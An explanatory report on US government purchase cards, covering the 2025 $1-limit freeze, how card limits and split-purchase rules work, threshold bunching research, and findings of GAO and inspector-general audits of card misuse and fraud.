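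Thomas, a payments analyst, pointed out that procurement software often sends orders below a certain amount to a card automatically, so an employee without a working card may have no way to place a small order. Agencies couldn't simply return to the old process if they had removed it from their systems.

GSA defended the $1 limit as a "commonly used risk mitigation best practice" and said a review process would still let mission-critical purchases through in good time. It was disappointed that some employees considered "proper and sensible oversight" a burden.

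The 30-day order lapsed on 28 March, but much of the tightening continued. GSA told agencies to keep reducing their cards to the minimum they needed, and from August it asked for a monthly count of cards with limits above $1. It archived this guidance on 13 January 2026. At GSA itself, a travel card now had a $1 limit unless the employee had an approved trip, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Risk Assessment* by GSA's inspector general. This limit brought back prior approval in a form the bank could enforce.

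Nobody seems to have published a measured saving or cost for the freeze. GAO, which has been examining the wider cost-cutting campaign, found that DOGE had claimed savings that never happened or that it could not substantiate (Robles, 2026, *DOGE took credit for savings that never happened, watchdog finds*). Another GAO audit dealt with cancelled technology contracts rather than cards (Wilkinson, 2026, *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money*).

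The best available clue is in GSA's annual totals for all card types. GSA's *Statistics and Reports* lists total spending of $39.7 billion in fiscal year 2024, with an average charge of $441. The 2025 edition lists total spending of $39.4 billion and an average charge of $480. Spending fell by less than 1%, while the implied number of charges fell by about 9%, from 90 million to 82 million. Refunds fell by $35 million.

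If the freeze had eliminated a lot of waste, spending might have fallen further. The totals would also be consistent with employees buying much the same things in fewer, larger orders. But the totals include fuel cards, which were never frozen, and more than four months of spending before the freeze began. They also don't show how many small purchases agencies moved to purchase orders, where each might have cost another $27 to process, or how many they went without.

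## How do card limits work, and how do buyers get around them?

The $1 limit in the 2025 freeze was an extreme setting of a control that every purchasing card has. A cardholder can ignore a policy manual, but a card with a $1,000 per-transaction limit will be declined for a $1,001 purchase. The cardholder can still get around the limit by asking the shop to split the purchase into two charges of $500.50.

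### What the bank can limit

U.S. Bank, which has issued federal cards, lets an employer limit the size of a single purchase, the total for a 30-day billing cycle, the number and value of charges in a day or month, and the categories of seller. Issuers can often also tie a card number to specific merchants, which is how many virtual cards work.

| Limit | Example | What it stops | What still gets through |
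|---|---|---|---|
| Single transaction | $1,000 | One charge of $1,640 | Two charges of $820 |
| Billing cycle | $5,000 | A sixth $1,000 charge in the cycle | $5,000 of waste in every cycle |
| Number of charges | Three a day | Ten charges in an afternoon | The same ten charges over four days |
| Merchant category | No cash machines | A cash withdrawal | Personal shopping at an allowed type of shop |
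| Named merchant | One pump supplier | A charge from any other seller | An inflated price, or a pump nobody needs |

These tests use only the card, the seller, the amount and the time. Spend-management software can also use the receipt or the reason for the purchase, which the bank doesn't have.

Dollar limits cap losses from any cause, but they are usually high. Suppose the technician who bought the $240 pump normally spends $1,200 a month on a card with a $5,000 monthly limit. A dishonest technician could steal another $3,800 a month, or $45,600 a year, without the bank declining a charge. The agency could cut the limit to $1,500, but then the bank would decline legitimate purchases in a month when several pumps break. The limits also apply to each card separately, so ten such cardholders in one office can spend $50,000 a month.

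A daily cap on the number of charges probably works better against outsiders than against delegates. Someone with a stolen card number has to spend quickly, before the owner notices, but an employee who reaches the cap can make the remaining purchases the next day.

Blocking a merchant category works well when no cardholder needs to buy from that kind of seller. GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) describes an Interior Department employee who took more than 100 cash advances from cash machines for personal gain, worth about $24,300. The advances averaged less than $243, so a single-transaction limit would have been little help, but a block on cash machines would have stopped them all. The employee's card was also a travel card, and travellers sometimes need cash, which may explain why nobody had blocked cash advances. Category blocks are much less useful for shops that sell many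 kinds of goods, because the category code describes the seller's business and not the items bought.

### The Land Cruiser and the three cheques

Some purchasing card accounts come with convenience cheques for paying sellers who don't take cards. At the end of fiscal year 2006, an employee of the Foreign Agricultural Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, used four of these cheques to buy two Toyotas for offices overseas. One person requesting the cars had a "large chunk of money" to use before the year ended. There wasn't time to complete a purchase abroad, so the employee bought the cars from a dealer in the United States and had them shipped.

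The Land Cruiser cost $57,811, but each cheque had a printed limit of $25,000. So the employee wrote two cheques for $25,000 and a third for $7,811. The fees on the three cheques came to more than $1,000.

Department policy required staff to buy vehicles through GSA unless they had a waiver. The employee, who had worked at the agency for 20 years, admitted breaking this rule on purpose because it was too cumbersome. The agency's managers took no action when they found out. GAO saw records showing that both cars had reached the offices that requested them, but didn't examine whether those offices needed them.

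By GAO's definition, this was an improper purchase, though there is no sign of theft. The limit on the cheques changed how the employee paid for the car but did not prevent the purchase, and the government paid the extra fees.

Department of Energy policy capped convenience cheques at $3,000, or $10,000 in an emergency with special approval. One cardholder breached the policy by using cheques to pay more than $110,000 in relocation costs for two employees. Apparently the cap was only a written rule, so the cardholder could still write cheques for larger amounts.

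### What counts as a split purchase

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's purchasing rulebook, prohibits split purchases. Under FAR's *13.003 Policy* (2025), agencies may not break down a requirement worth more than the micropurchase threshold into smaller purchases "merely to" avoid the rules that apply above it. The US Army's card rules, in *Split Purchases*, define a split purchase as intentionally breaking down a known requirement to stay within the cardholder's single-purchase limit or the micropurchase threshold, and so avoid other purchasing methods or competition. The requirement is the total quantity and price that the cardholder knows about at the time of purchase.

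Honest repeat buying can look exactly like a split purchase on a statement. In the Army's example, a cardholder gets a request for $6,000 of goods on Monday and places the order. On Wednesday the same customer asks for another $5,000 of goods from the same seller. The charges total $11,000, which was over the threshold until October 2025, but they aren't a split purchase because the cardholder didn't know on Monday that the second request was coming. If both requests had arrived on Monday, the same two charges would have broken the rule.

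Under this definition, a cardholder who saves up requests and buys once a day must treat the day's requests as one requirement, while one who buys as each request comes in can treat them separately. The rule therefore gives cardholders a reason not to combine orders, even when a larger order would earn a discount.

Suppose an office knows that it needs 30 chairs at $600 each, a total of $18,000, and the threshold is $15,000. There are several ways to split the order:

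- **Days:** the cardholder buys 15 chairs this week and 15 next week.
- **Sellers:** the cardholder buys 15 chairs from each of two shops.
- **Colleagues:** two cardholders with the same supervisor buy 15 each.
- **Cards:** one employee who holds two cards puts 15 chairs on each.
- **Invoices:** the seller delivers all 30 but bills them as two orders of 15.

The Army also adds up the cost of recurring services. Many services have a threshold of only $2,500. A cleaning contract at $300 a month is under that each month but comes to $3,600 over the year, so a cardholder who knows the office will need cleaning all year should treat it as a $3,600 purchase.

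Cardholders may split purchases to help a friend's business, or because they need chairs and don't want to wait for the purchasing office. Both are improper, and in both cases the agency loses the chance to compare quotes. Auditors found that split transactions remained a problem even on GSA's own cards, according to *Short Take*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Kelly.

The federal wording is changing because the whole FAR is being rewritten. The new text, in *FAR Overhaul*, moves the ban to another part of the rulebook and prohibits agencies from dividing requirements "merely to permit use of a specific procedure". Nearly all agencies have already adopted the rewrite through temporary exceptions to the old rules, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Wiley. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes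 the rulebook, formally proposed this part on 18 September 2026 and took comments until 19 October.

### A rule for finding splits

Auditors can look for splits by grouping charges that come from the same seller and the same cost centre (the unit whose budget pays) within a few days of each other. If T is the limit and a₁, a₂, …, aₙ are the charges in a group, the group is suspicious when

every aᵢ ≤ T, and a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ > T

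Here are six invented charges, with a limit of $1,000 and a window of five days.

| Date | Cardholder | Cost centre | Seller | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | A | North building | City Pumps | $880 |
| 4 March | B | North building | City Pumps | $760 |
| 9 March | C | South building | Hill Electrical | $640 |
| 11 March | C | South building | Hill Electrical | $590 |
| 16 March | D | Workshop | Ace Tools | $900 |
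| 17 March | D | Workshop | Budget Tools | $850 |

The pumps together cost $1,640, so the rule flags them. They are a true split because A knew on 3 March that the building needed both pumps and asked B to buy one. A search of each card separately would have missed this.

The rule also flags the electrical supplies, which total $1,230, but this is a false alarm because one light fitting failed on 9 March and another two days later.

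The rule misses the tools purchase because D split a single request for $1,750 of tools between two shops, and the rule doesn't add together charges from different shops.

A reviewer can't tell the pumps from the light fittings using the card data alone. They have to find the original requests and check when the cardholder received them, which takes much longer than running the search.

Ignoring the seller would catch the tool purchases, but it would also flag any office that made five ordinary $240 purchases in five days. A longer window would catch buyers who wait longer between split purchases, but it would also flag more coincidences. Grouping sellers by merchant category code might be a better compromise, since the two tool shops probably have the same code.

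Catching a split purchase after the sale rarely recovers any money, because the goods are usually fine and nobody knows what a second quote would have been. Searching for splits is worthwhile mainly if it discourages future ones, which requires somebody to act on the results. The Land Cruiser cheques were each for $25,000 or less and totalled $57,811, so they would have been easy to flag, provided the agency's data named the dealer. But the agency's managers learned about the purchase anyway and did nothing.

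### From $2,500 to $15,000

The micropurchase threshold has risen sixfold since the government created it, as the government's own *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* records.

| In force from | General threshold |
|---|---|
| December 1994 | $2,500 |
| September 2006 | $3,000 |
| October 2015 | $3,500 |
| August 2020 | $10,000 |
| October 2025 | $15,000 |

Inflation explains less than half of the increase in the threshold since 1994. Consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since then, which would have raised $2,500 to about $5,400. Congress decided on the big jump when it approved the $10,000 threshold in December 2017, according to GSA's *FAR Amendment* (2020). The regulation was not updated to match until more than two and a half years later.

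The latest rise was an inflation adjustment, which the law requires every five years. The law excludes some thresholds from these adjustments, so the limits for construction work and many services are still $2,000 and $2,500. For certain emergencies, the threshold is now $25,000 inside the United States and $40,000 outside it. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a general threshold of $25,000, but the FAR Council replied in its *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) notice that this was outside the scope of the rule.

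Raising the threshold reduces splitting because fewer purchases are worth splitting, but fewer reported splits don't necessarily mean that an agency has become better at buying. In the mid-2000s, someone at the Department of Homeland Security wanted three computers from a particular seller for just over $8,000. The threshold was $2,500, so the cardholder had to get competing quotes. GAO found that the cardholder had asked the requester to supply two "higher priced" quotes, which made the preferred seller look cheapest. Under today's higher threshold, the cardholder could buy the computers without any other quotes, as long as the price seemed reasonable. There would be no violation, but the government would be no more likely to get a good price.

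A higher threshold also makes the remaining splits harder to spot. A $20,000 order can be split into two charges under a $15,000 threshold, but a $2,500 threshold requires at least eight, which look strange next to each other on a statement.

The threshold mainly affects how much money cardholders can spend without competition. In the year to June 2006, when it was $2,500, purchases above it made up 3% of federal purchase card transactions but about 44% of the money spent, according to GAO. The government could therefore apply its stricter rules to nearly half the money while slowing few purchases. But in GAO's sample of these larger purchases, 34 lacked proper authorisation, and ten of these had no evidence of competition.

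The FAR Council estimated how many awards the 2025 increase from $10,000 to $15,000 would bring under the threshold. In fiscal years 2022 to 2024, the federal contract database recorded an average of about 562,000 awards a year of up to $10,000, and another 49,321 between $10,000 and $15,000. The increase therefore adds about 9% to the number of recorded awards under the threshold. The added awards must be worth between $493 million and $740 million a year in total.

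The break-even calculation for cards gives a rough idea of whether this is a good trade. If each award costs $27 less to process, agencies save about $1.3 million a year, but they lose about $15 million to $22 million if competing quotes would have cut prices by 3%. Contracting officers may spend far more than $27 processing an order of this size, but the saving would have to be at least $300 per award to offset a 3% loss. The database leaves out most card purchases, so these figures don't measure the full effect.

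Under the rewritten FAR, buyers must verify the price of a micropurchase only if they have reason to doubt it or don't understand the market, because checking may cost more than it saves. This makes sense for the pump, but a 5% overcharge on a $15,000 order is $750, enough to pay for more than 15 hours of the supervisor's time.

### Bunching below a threshold

Economists can detect evasion without examining individual purchases. They count the purchases in each price band and look for bunching, which means more purchases than expected just under a threshold and fewer than expected just over it. If the threshold were $15,000, for example, they would estimate the expected counts by fitting a smooth curve to the purchases further from $15,000.

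| Price band | Expected | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $13,000–$14,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| $14,000–$15,000 | 91 | 145 | +54 |
| $15,000–$16,000 | 83 | 45 | −38 |
| $16,000–$17,000 | 75 | 59 | −16 |
| $17,000–$18,000 | 68 | 68 | 0 |

There were 54 more purchases than expected below the threshold and 54 fewer above it. Buyers appear to have moved about 54 purchases below the threshold, or 37% of those in the band just below it. The method can't identify which ones, and some of the changes may have been harmless. For example, a buyer might have dropped an optional extra to save time, which costs the agency nothing.

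Sellers also like round numbers, so purchases might cluster just under $15,000 even without a threshold. A change in the threshold helps separate the two explanations. If the cluster was just under $10,000 before October 2025 and moved to just under $15,000 afterwards, sellers' pricing habits are an unlikely cause.

Bunching is also a poor way to find some kinds of split. Two of the Land Cruiser cheques were exactly at the limit, but the third was far below it. When a cardholder divides a $16,000 order into two charges of $8,000, neither is near $15,000.

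The best evidence on how buyers get around limits comes from public contracts, which are mostly much larger than card purchases. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms could compete for contracts below new thresholds. They compared contract values before and after the reform and found that contracts had bunched just below the thresholds. The effect was clear for construction and services and weaker for goods, perhaps because the estimate for a building repair is easier to lower than the price of a known number of chairs.

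The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, which can hide their owners. This suggests that many officials weren't just avoiding paperwork, since saving time gives them no reason to favour such firms. It doesn't prove corruption in any one case or show how much the public overpaid. Palguta's *Concealed Ownership of Contractors, Manipulation of Tenders* found a similar pattern in more than 15,300 Czech tenders from 2005 to 2010. After the reform, manipulation increased much more among tenders won by firms with anonymous owners. This isn't really independent confirmation, because the study covers the same country and reform.

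Celis, Titl and Schotanus (2024), in *Discretion and Political Favoritism*, found Czech construction contracts concentrated just below the thresholds both before and after the thresholds changed in 2012 and 2016.

*Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found substantial bunching, a sign of manipulation, in Italian public works contracts from administrations led by appointed officials, but not in contracts from those led by elected officials.

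These results don't settle whether giving buyers more freedom is a bad idea. Comparing contracts just below a threshold with those just above it assumes that the two groups are otherwise alike. Palguta and Pertold point out that manipulation violates this assumption. If officials with something to hide move their contracts below the threshold, results there will look bad even if the extra freedom doesn't harm anyone else's purchases.

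In the Pakistan experiment, where autonomy lowered prices, researchers chose at random who got it. The Czech officials who manipulated their contracts had chosen to take more freedom, so they probably included more people who planned to misuse it. An employer might get some of the benefit of autonomy without attracting such people by allowing purchases up to a fairly high limit and checking a random sample of them. Buyers would then have less reason to aim just under the limit, at $14,900 for example, because someone might still ask about other quotes.

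## What have audits of United States government purchase cards found?

Auditors have learned much of what they know about federal purchase cards by checking random samples of past purchases. Since 2001, GAO has repeatedly sampled charges and asked agencies for the paperwork. In many cases the agency couldn't show that anyone except the cardholder had approved the purchase or received the goods. These audits have found far fewer proven thefts, but nobody has measured how common theft is.

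### Audits of single agencies, 2001 to 2006

The number of federal purchase card accounts rose from 130,000 in fiscal year 1995 to about 670,000 in 2000. Many agencies didn't add adequate safeguards as their programmes grew, according to the Congressional Research Service.

GAO reported on two Navy units in November 2001, and in 2002 it published results for 13 Army, Navy and Air Force sites. Its auditors tested random samples of purchases for several controls. GAO kept testing two of these in later audits, authorisation (someone other than the cardholder approved the purchase) and independent receipt (someone other than the cardholder signed for the goods).

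| Audit | Published | No proper authorisation | No independent receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, five sites | 2002 | 25–69% | 55–87% |
| Navy, four sites | 2002 | 80–98% | 58–67% |
| Air Force, four sites | 2002 | 69–87% | 53–68% |
| Department of Homeland Security | 2006 | 45% | 63% |

At the worst Army site, 87% of purchases had no evidence that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods or services. The military figures are ranges across individual sites, so they don't give a rate for the whole Army or Navy. Each estimate could be off by as much as 14 percentage points.

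The Homeland Security figures come from GAO's *Purchase Cards* (2006), a joint audit with the department's inspector general, an independent watchdog inside the agency. It covers five months from June 2005, a period that included the response to Hurricane Katrina. Some of the causes of the missing paperwork were unrelated to the storm. The department had only a draft card manual because its branches couldn't agree on how to apply it. Three approving officials were each responsible for more than 30 cardholders, although GAO recommends a maximum of seven. The Coast Guard had one person overseeing $227 million of card spending a year.

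The auditors also looked for 433 items that the department's staff had bought with cards, including boats, laptops and printers, and couldn't find 154 of them. One cardholder paid double the retail price for flat-bottomed boats.

The government first responded by cutting the number of cards. In April 2002 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets federal management rules, told agencies to consider deactivating every card without a demonstrated need. By 2006 the number of accounts had fallen to about 300,000, which left agencies with fewer cardholders to supervise. But total card spending rose from $12.3 billion to $17.8 billion in the six years to 2006, so average annual spending per account roughly tripled, from about $18,000 to $59,000.

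### The 2008 audit of the whole government

In 2008 GAO published an audit of card purchases by executive agencies in the year to June 2006. Using data from the five banks that issued the cards, its auditors drew a random sample of 96 purchases from more than 16 million charges over $50, worth almost $14 billion in total. They drew another random sample of 96 from more than 600,000 charges above the micropurchase threshold of $2,500, worth nearly $6 billion in total.

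The auditors accepted fairly modest evidence. For a purchase of up to $2,500, they counted an emailed request from a responsible official as authorisation. They also accepted a general permission for routine purchases if an approving official reviewed the purchases later. Larger purchases needed approval in advance, plus competing quotes or a reason for not getting them. The auditors accepted another person's initials on a packing slip as evidence of independent receipt, provided the paperwork matched the charge.

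| Purchases | No proper authorisation | No independent receipt | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50 | 15% (8–23%) | 34% (25–44%) | 41% (31–51%) |
| Over $2,500 | 35% (26–45%) | 30% (21–39%) | 48% (38–58%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Ninety-six purchases may seem too few to represent 16 million, but the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the size of the sample, not the size of the population. If a share p of a sample of n purchases fails, the margin of error is about

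1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.41 and n = 96, this comes to 0.10, or ten percentage points either way.

These rates count purchases rather than dollars, so they don't mean that 41% of the $14 billion went unchecked. Some purchases failed both tests. Adding the separate failure rates and subtracting the combined rate puts that share at about 8% of purchases over $50 and 17% of those over $2,500. The agency therefore had no good evidence that a second person was involved at either stage for roughly one in six of the larger purchases.

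GSA objected to the term "failure rate". It argued that not every purchase needs prior approval and independent receipt, and that the auditors had failed some purchases that were appropriate. GAO replied that authorisation is the main way to be sure a purchase is for official use.

GSA's argument was reasonable for cheap items. If a supervisor's time costs $48 an hour, spending five minutes to confirm the delivery of a $60 box of paper costs $4. The check is worthwhile only if it prevents the loss of more than one box in 15. The auditors had themselves recommended a threshold below which nobody needs to document independent receipt, and GAO later recorded that GSA set it at $75 in August 2009.

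The auditors also tried to trace 1,058 items that were valuable or easy to steal, such as servers, laptops, cameras and iPods. They asked agencies for photographs showing the serial numbers. The agencies couldn't account for 458 of the items, which had cost over $1.8 million of the $2.7 million total, and GAO considered them lost or stolen.

One Army purchase greatly affects these totals. It consisted of 256 pieces of equipment for 16 sets of servers, which cost more than $1.5 million, and the Army could produce only one photograph, without serial numbers. Without this purchase, 202 of the remaining 802 items were missing, or about a quarter. The auditors didn't choose the items at random, so neither the totals nor this fraction applies to government property in general.

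### Why the audit gives no fraud rate

The random samples measure how often a control was missing, not how often someone stole. If our technician bought the $240 pump, installed it the same afternoon and forgot to ask a colleague to sign for it, the purchase would fail the test for independent receipt even though the government received the pump. A fraudulent purchase can also pass. The cardholder and supervisor who together made nearly $400,000 of fraudulent purchases could have supplied all the signatures an auditor required.

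To find actual misuse, the auditors searched the bank data for sellers of personal goods, heavy spending at the end of the year, many convenience cheques to one person, and several charges by one cardholder at the same seller on the same day. The last of these searches found more than $600 million of apparent split purchases in a year, though some may have been legitimate separate purchases.

GAO auditors examined the documents for over 550 of the thousands of charges that looked suspicious. They found steakhouse dinners for 81 people at $160 each, and Brooks Brothers suits and accessories at $2,300 per person. Because the auditors picked suspicious charges, the share they found to be improper doesn't show how often ordinary purchases are improper. GAO said it couldn't determine the overall extent of fraud.

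Investigating every purchase in the random sample wouldn't have solved this problem, because 96 purchases are too few to measure rare fraud. If one in 1,000 of the 16 million purchases were fraudulent, there would be about 16,000 fraudulent purchases, but a random sample of 96 would have a 91% chance of containing none of them.

### The Forest Service cheques

The largest fraud in the 2008 audit was at the Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture. From October 2000 to September 2006, a purchasing agent wrote about 180 convenience cheques to her live-in boyfriend, with whom she shared a bank account. She took more than $642,000 this way from the national budget for fighting fires. The money went on gambling, car and mortgage payments, and shopping.

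Several ordinary controls should have caught this. There were no goods, so she would have had to forge proof of receipt if anyone had asked for it. If an approving official had asked what the payee supplied for each payment, she would have needed a convincing answer two or three times a month. Limits on individual payments were little help because the cheques averaged only about $3,600. Blocks on categories of seller probably didn't help either, since a cheque can go to someone who isn't a merchant.

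She was also a coordinator of the agency's card programme. Coordinators usually sample transactions for fraud, so she would have known what the checks were and may have been responsible for some of them. Auditors can't see this failure of segregation of duties when they look at one purchase at a time.

The agency noticed nothing until a whistleblower contacted the department's inspector general in 2006. The employee later pleaded guilty and went to prison. A search for people who had received an unusual number of cheques would probably have found her boyfriend much sooner. If she took the money at a steady rate, catching her after six months would have limited the loss to about $54,000.

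Reviewers can miss misuse even when there are few transactions to check. One approving official didn't notice that a postmaster had charged more than $1,100 to online dating services, although these were the only charges on the postmaster's card during the audit period.

Late detection also makes it harder to recover money from sellers. A subcontractor made 91 charges totalling $115,000 to another Forest Service card for fitting tyres. The cardholder and approving official took nine months to notice a problem. The bank allowed disputes only within 60 days, so the agency could recover just $39,000, about a third of the total.

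### The two "higher priced" quotes

A Homeland Security cardholder bought three computers after asking the requester for two "higher priced" quotes. An honest comparison could have produced the same file, with three quotes and an order to the cheapest seller. But the rule was meant to find out whether another seller was cheaper, and the cardholder had asked only for quotes that couldn't show this. The price might have been fair, but the government had no better reason to believe so than it would have had with one quote.

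An Army cardholder broke the same rule more openly, buying over $12,000 of computer equipment without documenting quotes from three sellers. An auditor can spot that by counting the quotes, but catching the Homeland Security case requires knowing who chose the other sellers and what instructions those sellers had. A better control would have been for the cardholder to contact the sellers directly and give them all the same specification.

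### The reforms of 2005 to 2012

OMB issued its first full set of card rules in August 2005, as Appendix B to Circular A-123, its guidance on internal control. Agencies had to plan how they would manage their cards, train staff and address the risk of misuse. The 2008 audit provides little evidence of whether the rules worked, because the year it sampled began only a month before they came out.

OMB revised the appendix in January 2009 in response to that audit. The new version covered convenience cheques. In it, OMB told agencies to document independent receipt where appropriate, and told cardholders and approving officials to repay erroneous charges that they hadn't disputed. Later that year, GSA issued a directive requiring prior approval for each micropurchase, according to GAO.

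Congress then turned many of these practices into law with the Government Charge Card Abuse Prevention Act of 2012. As the Congressional Research Service explains, civilian agencies must, among other things:

- give every cardholder an approving official who is someone else
- have both of them compare the statement with receipts
- review periodically whether each cardholder still needs a card
- cancel the card as soon as its holder leaves
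- use effective systems to identify bad purchases, and try to recover the money.

The Act also made inspectors general responsible for assessing the risks and auditing purchases. Agencies that spend more than $10 million a year on purchase cards must report violations to OMB twice a year, jointly with their inspectors general.

OMB lets agencies design their own controls, so the process is not uniform. In fiscal year 2014, some agencies still did not require anyone other than the cardholder to confirm receipt of micropurchases.

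### The 2017 audit of small purchases

The next government-wide audit, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), reported more favourable results. It covered micropurchases in fiscal year 2014, when the threshold was $3,000. The auditors randomly sampled 300 of more than 17 million purchases, 100 each from the Department of Defense, Veterans Affairs and the other agencies combined. They weighted the results to represent the whole government except the Interior Department.

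The auditors looked for a detailed receipt, a request or approval made before the purchase, and an approving official's sign-off after it. An estimated 22% of purchases lacked at least one of these. The receipt was missing or inadequate for 6% of purchases, the request or prior approval for 12%, and the later sign-off for 11%. Some approving officials signed off only after the auditors had asked for the evidence.

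Veterans Affairs did better than the other agencies, with 13% of its records incomplete. This may be because its online system tracked each purchase from order to approval. Agency staff were not always to blame for missing records. One bank kept approval histories for only two years, although the agencies were relying on it to keep them for three.

The auditors left Interior out of the main estimate because it let cardholders make most micropurchases without a documented request or prior approval. They recommended that Interior require these documents. Interior replied that this would cost more than it saved, and never adopted the recommendation, according to GAO. Neither side published a calculation, so it is hard to say who was right. Interior's staff fight fires and work in remote places where asking first can be impractical, but the auditors had suggested a cheap compromise in which a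 cardholder would get one approval a year for a list of routine purchases.

An estimated 2% of purchases were improper. The sample included five: a $2 charge approved by mistake, a split purchase, a uniform purchase made by the requester instead of the cardholder, and two purchases with no documents. The auditors found no sign of fraud in the 298 purchases that had at least some documents.

The auditors also examined 20 suspicious purchases and classed none of them as improper. One was a fraudulent iTunes charge on a compromised account, but the cardholder had spotted it and the agency got its money back. Another charge, at a doughnut shop, was for a Coast Guard ship whose approved menu included doughnuts. Two wigs bought through PayPal were for a patient at a veterans' hospital. Cardholders at the housing department seemed to be paying themselves, but the department was using the cards to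 pay its building inspectors.

### Had the controls improved?

The fall from 41% to 22% looks like a big improvement, but the two audits used different tests.

| | 2008 audit | 2017 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | Over $50, with no upper limit | Up to $3,000 |
| Random sample | 96, plus 96 over $2,500 | 300 |
| No proper authorisation, or no request or prior approval | 15% | 12% |
| No independent receipt | 34% | 28%, where the agency required it |
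| Main failure rate | 41% | 22% |
| Suspicious purchases examined | Over 550 | 20 |

The main rate for 2017 leaves out independent receipt, which was the most common failure in 2008. GAO tested it separately on the 184 sampled purchases where agency policy required it. The estimated failure rate was 28% (plus or minus seven points), compared with 34% (plus or minus about ten points) in the earlier audit. These ranges overlap so much that there may have been no improvement. At the Department of Defense, 38 of the 97 purchases that needed independent receipt failed the test. The figures for authorisation are also too close to show a clear change.

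Leaving out large purchases can't explain much of the fall in the main rate, because only about 4% of the charges in the first 2008 population were above the threshold. It probably helps explain why the later audit had no spectacular cases, since the Land Cruiser, the three computers and the average Forest Service cheque all cost more than $2,500.

The auditors also searched much less. If one in 50 suspicious charges is improper, someone who examines 550 should expect to find 11 improper ones, but someone who examines 20 has a two-in-three chance of finding none.

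The reforms may still have reduced misuse. When the auditors searched the 2014 data for dating services, they found only a few charges, and the agencies had already received refunds for them. But the 2008 audit didn't estimate what share of all purchases were improper, so the share could already have been as low as 2% in 2006.

The later audit gives a rough upper limit on fraud. If 1% of micropurchases had been visibly fraudulent, a simple random sample of 298 would have contained at least one about 95% of the time. The true rate of visible fraud was therefore probably below 1%, although the weighting makes this calculation approximate. Even 1% would mean 170,000 fraudulent purchases a year. The auditors also relied on documents, which can be falsified. In the 2006 audit, GAO described a Coast Guard employee who had apparently taken laptops and falsified records to hide it.

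There is fairly strong evidence that most small purchases are legitimate even when the records are incomplete, but much weaker evidence on whether the reforms worked.

### Inspectors general since 2018

In the next large review, inspectors general at 20 agencies tested 1,255 high-risk purchases from fiscal year 2017. They found few examples of fraud, but 501 purchases broke at least one card policy, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service gives the rate as nearly 51%, though 501 is 40% of 1,255. Either rate applies only to purchases that the inspectors chose because they looked risky.

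The most common problem in the review was buying from the wrong source. Federal buyers must use certain suppliers when they can, including nonprofits that employ blind or disabled people. One cardholder paid $64.49 elsewhere for batteries that an approved source sold for $11.42. The Interior Department paid $338,212 in sales taxes in six months, although federal purchases are generally exempt. The tax averaged about $17 on each of 19,716 purchases, which shows how losses too small for a supervisor to pursue can add up across an agency.

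The review also found that technical controls didn't always work. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had blocked certain merchants, but its inspector general found that 20 purchases from them had gone through.

More recent audits have found similar problems. The National Archives inspector general's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) covers a small programme with about $5.1 million of purchases in fiscal year 2024. An accounting firm tested 49 high-risk purchases and found that 11 lacked adequate proof of receipt. One employee had saved a cardholder's number in a personal account on a shopping website.

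The firm also looked at 24 purchases from types of seller that the Archives normally blocked. For 19 of them, the staff who lifted the block hadn't obtained enough information to judge whether lifting it was necessary. Once staff lifted a block, the cardholder could keep buying from that type of seller until someone restored it, and the Archives had no process for restoring blocks.

Another cardholder paid one shipping company $3,209.77 and then $2,584.94 a minute later, for a single truckload. The total exceeded the cardholder's $5,000 limit. The simple rule for finding splits would have flagged this pair. In 2019 the inspector general recommended that approving officials look harder for split purchases, but the Archives hadn't acted on that advice by August 2025.

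USPS OIG's *Postal Regulatory Commission Purchase Card Expenses* (2026) describes more progress at the small agency that regulates the postal service. The auditors analysed 252 of the agency's 588 purchases over 22 months. Since an audit in 2022, the commission had updated its policies and begun to track every purchase electronically. Some documents were still missing, however, and staff didn't always use preferred sellers.

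### When agencies report their own violations

Many of the newest figures come from the agencies themselves. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration Charge Card Program Risk* (2026) rates the risk at Social Security as low, and the agency reported no card misuse in fiscal year 2025, when it spent about $21 million on purchase cards. But it hadn't sent OMB its required violation reports that year. Its card coordinator blamed a reorganisation of the programme after the 2025 freeze order. The agency submitted the report in March 2026, during the inspector general's review.

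EPA reported no violations for the six months to March 2026. Its inspector general had received no allegations of misuse and no information that contradicted the agency, according to EPA OIG's *OIG Report to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). In January, EPA OIG had told OMB that it hadn't audited, assessed or reviewed the card programme in the previous fiscal year.

These reports may be accurate, and the $1 limits during the freeze gave employees less opportunity to misuse their cards. But agencies have to report only confirmed violations, so a low count may just mean that they checked little, as with the losses that cities and counties reported. For almost six years, for example, the Forest Service didn't know of any problem with the cheques to the coordinator's boyfriend, so it would have had no violation to report. A violation report also isn't comparable with an audit that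 counts every missing receipt.

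## How common and how costly is expense fraud by employees?

Fraud investigators' case files are more useful than agencies' violation reports for learning how employees cheat, how long they get away with it and who catches them. Probably the largest collection of such cases is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 cases of occupational fraud in 143 countries, with a median loss of $104,000. Occupational fraud is the deliberate misuse of an employer's money or property for personal gain.

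### Four ways to cheat on an expense claim

The ACFE divides expense fraud into four schemes. Its founder, Joseph Wells, gave an example of each in *The Padding That Hurts* (Journal of Accountancy, 2003).

| Scheme | What the employee does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mischaracterised expense | Claims a personal cost as a business cost | Dinner with a friend, claimed as "business development" |
| Overstated expense | Inflates a real business cost | A $10 taxi receipt changed to $40 |
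| Fictitious expense | Invents a cost | A fake hotel bill made on a home computer |
| Multiple reimbursement | Claims the same cost more than once | A copied airline ticket, claimed again a month later |

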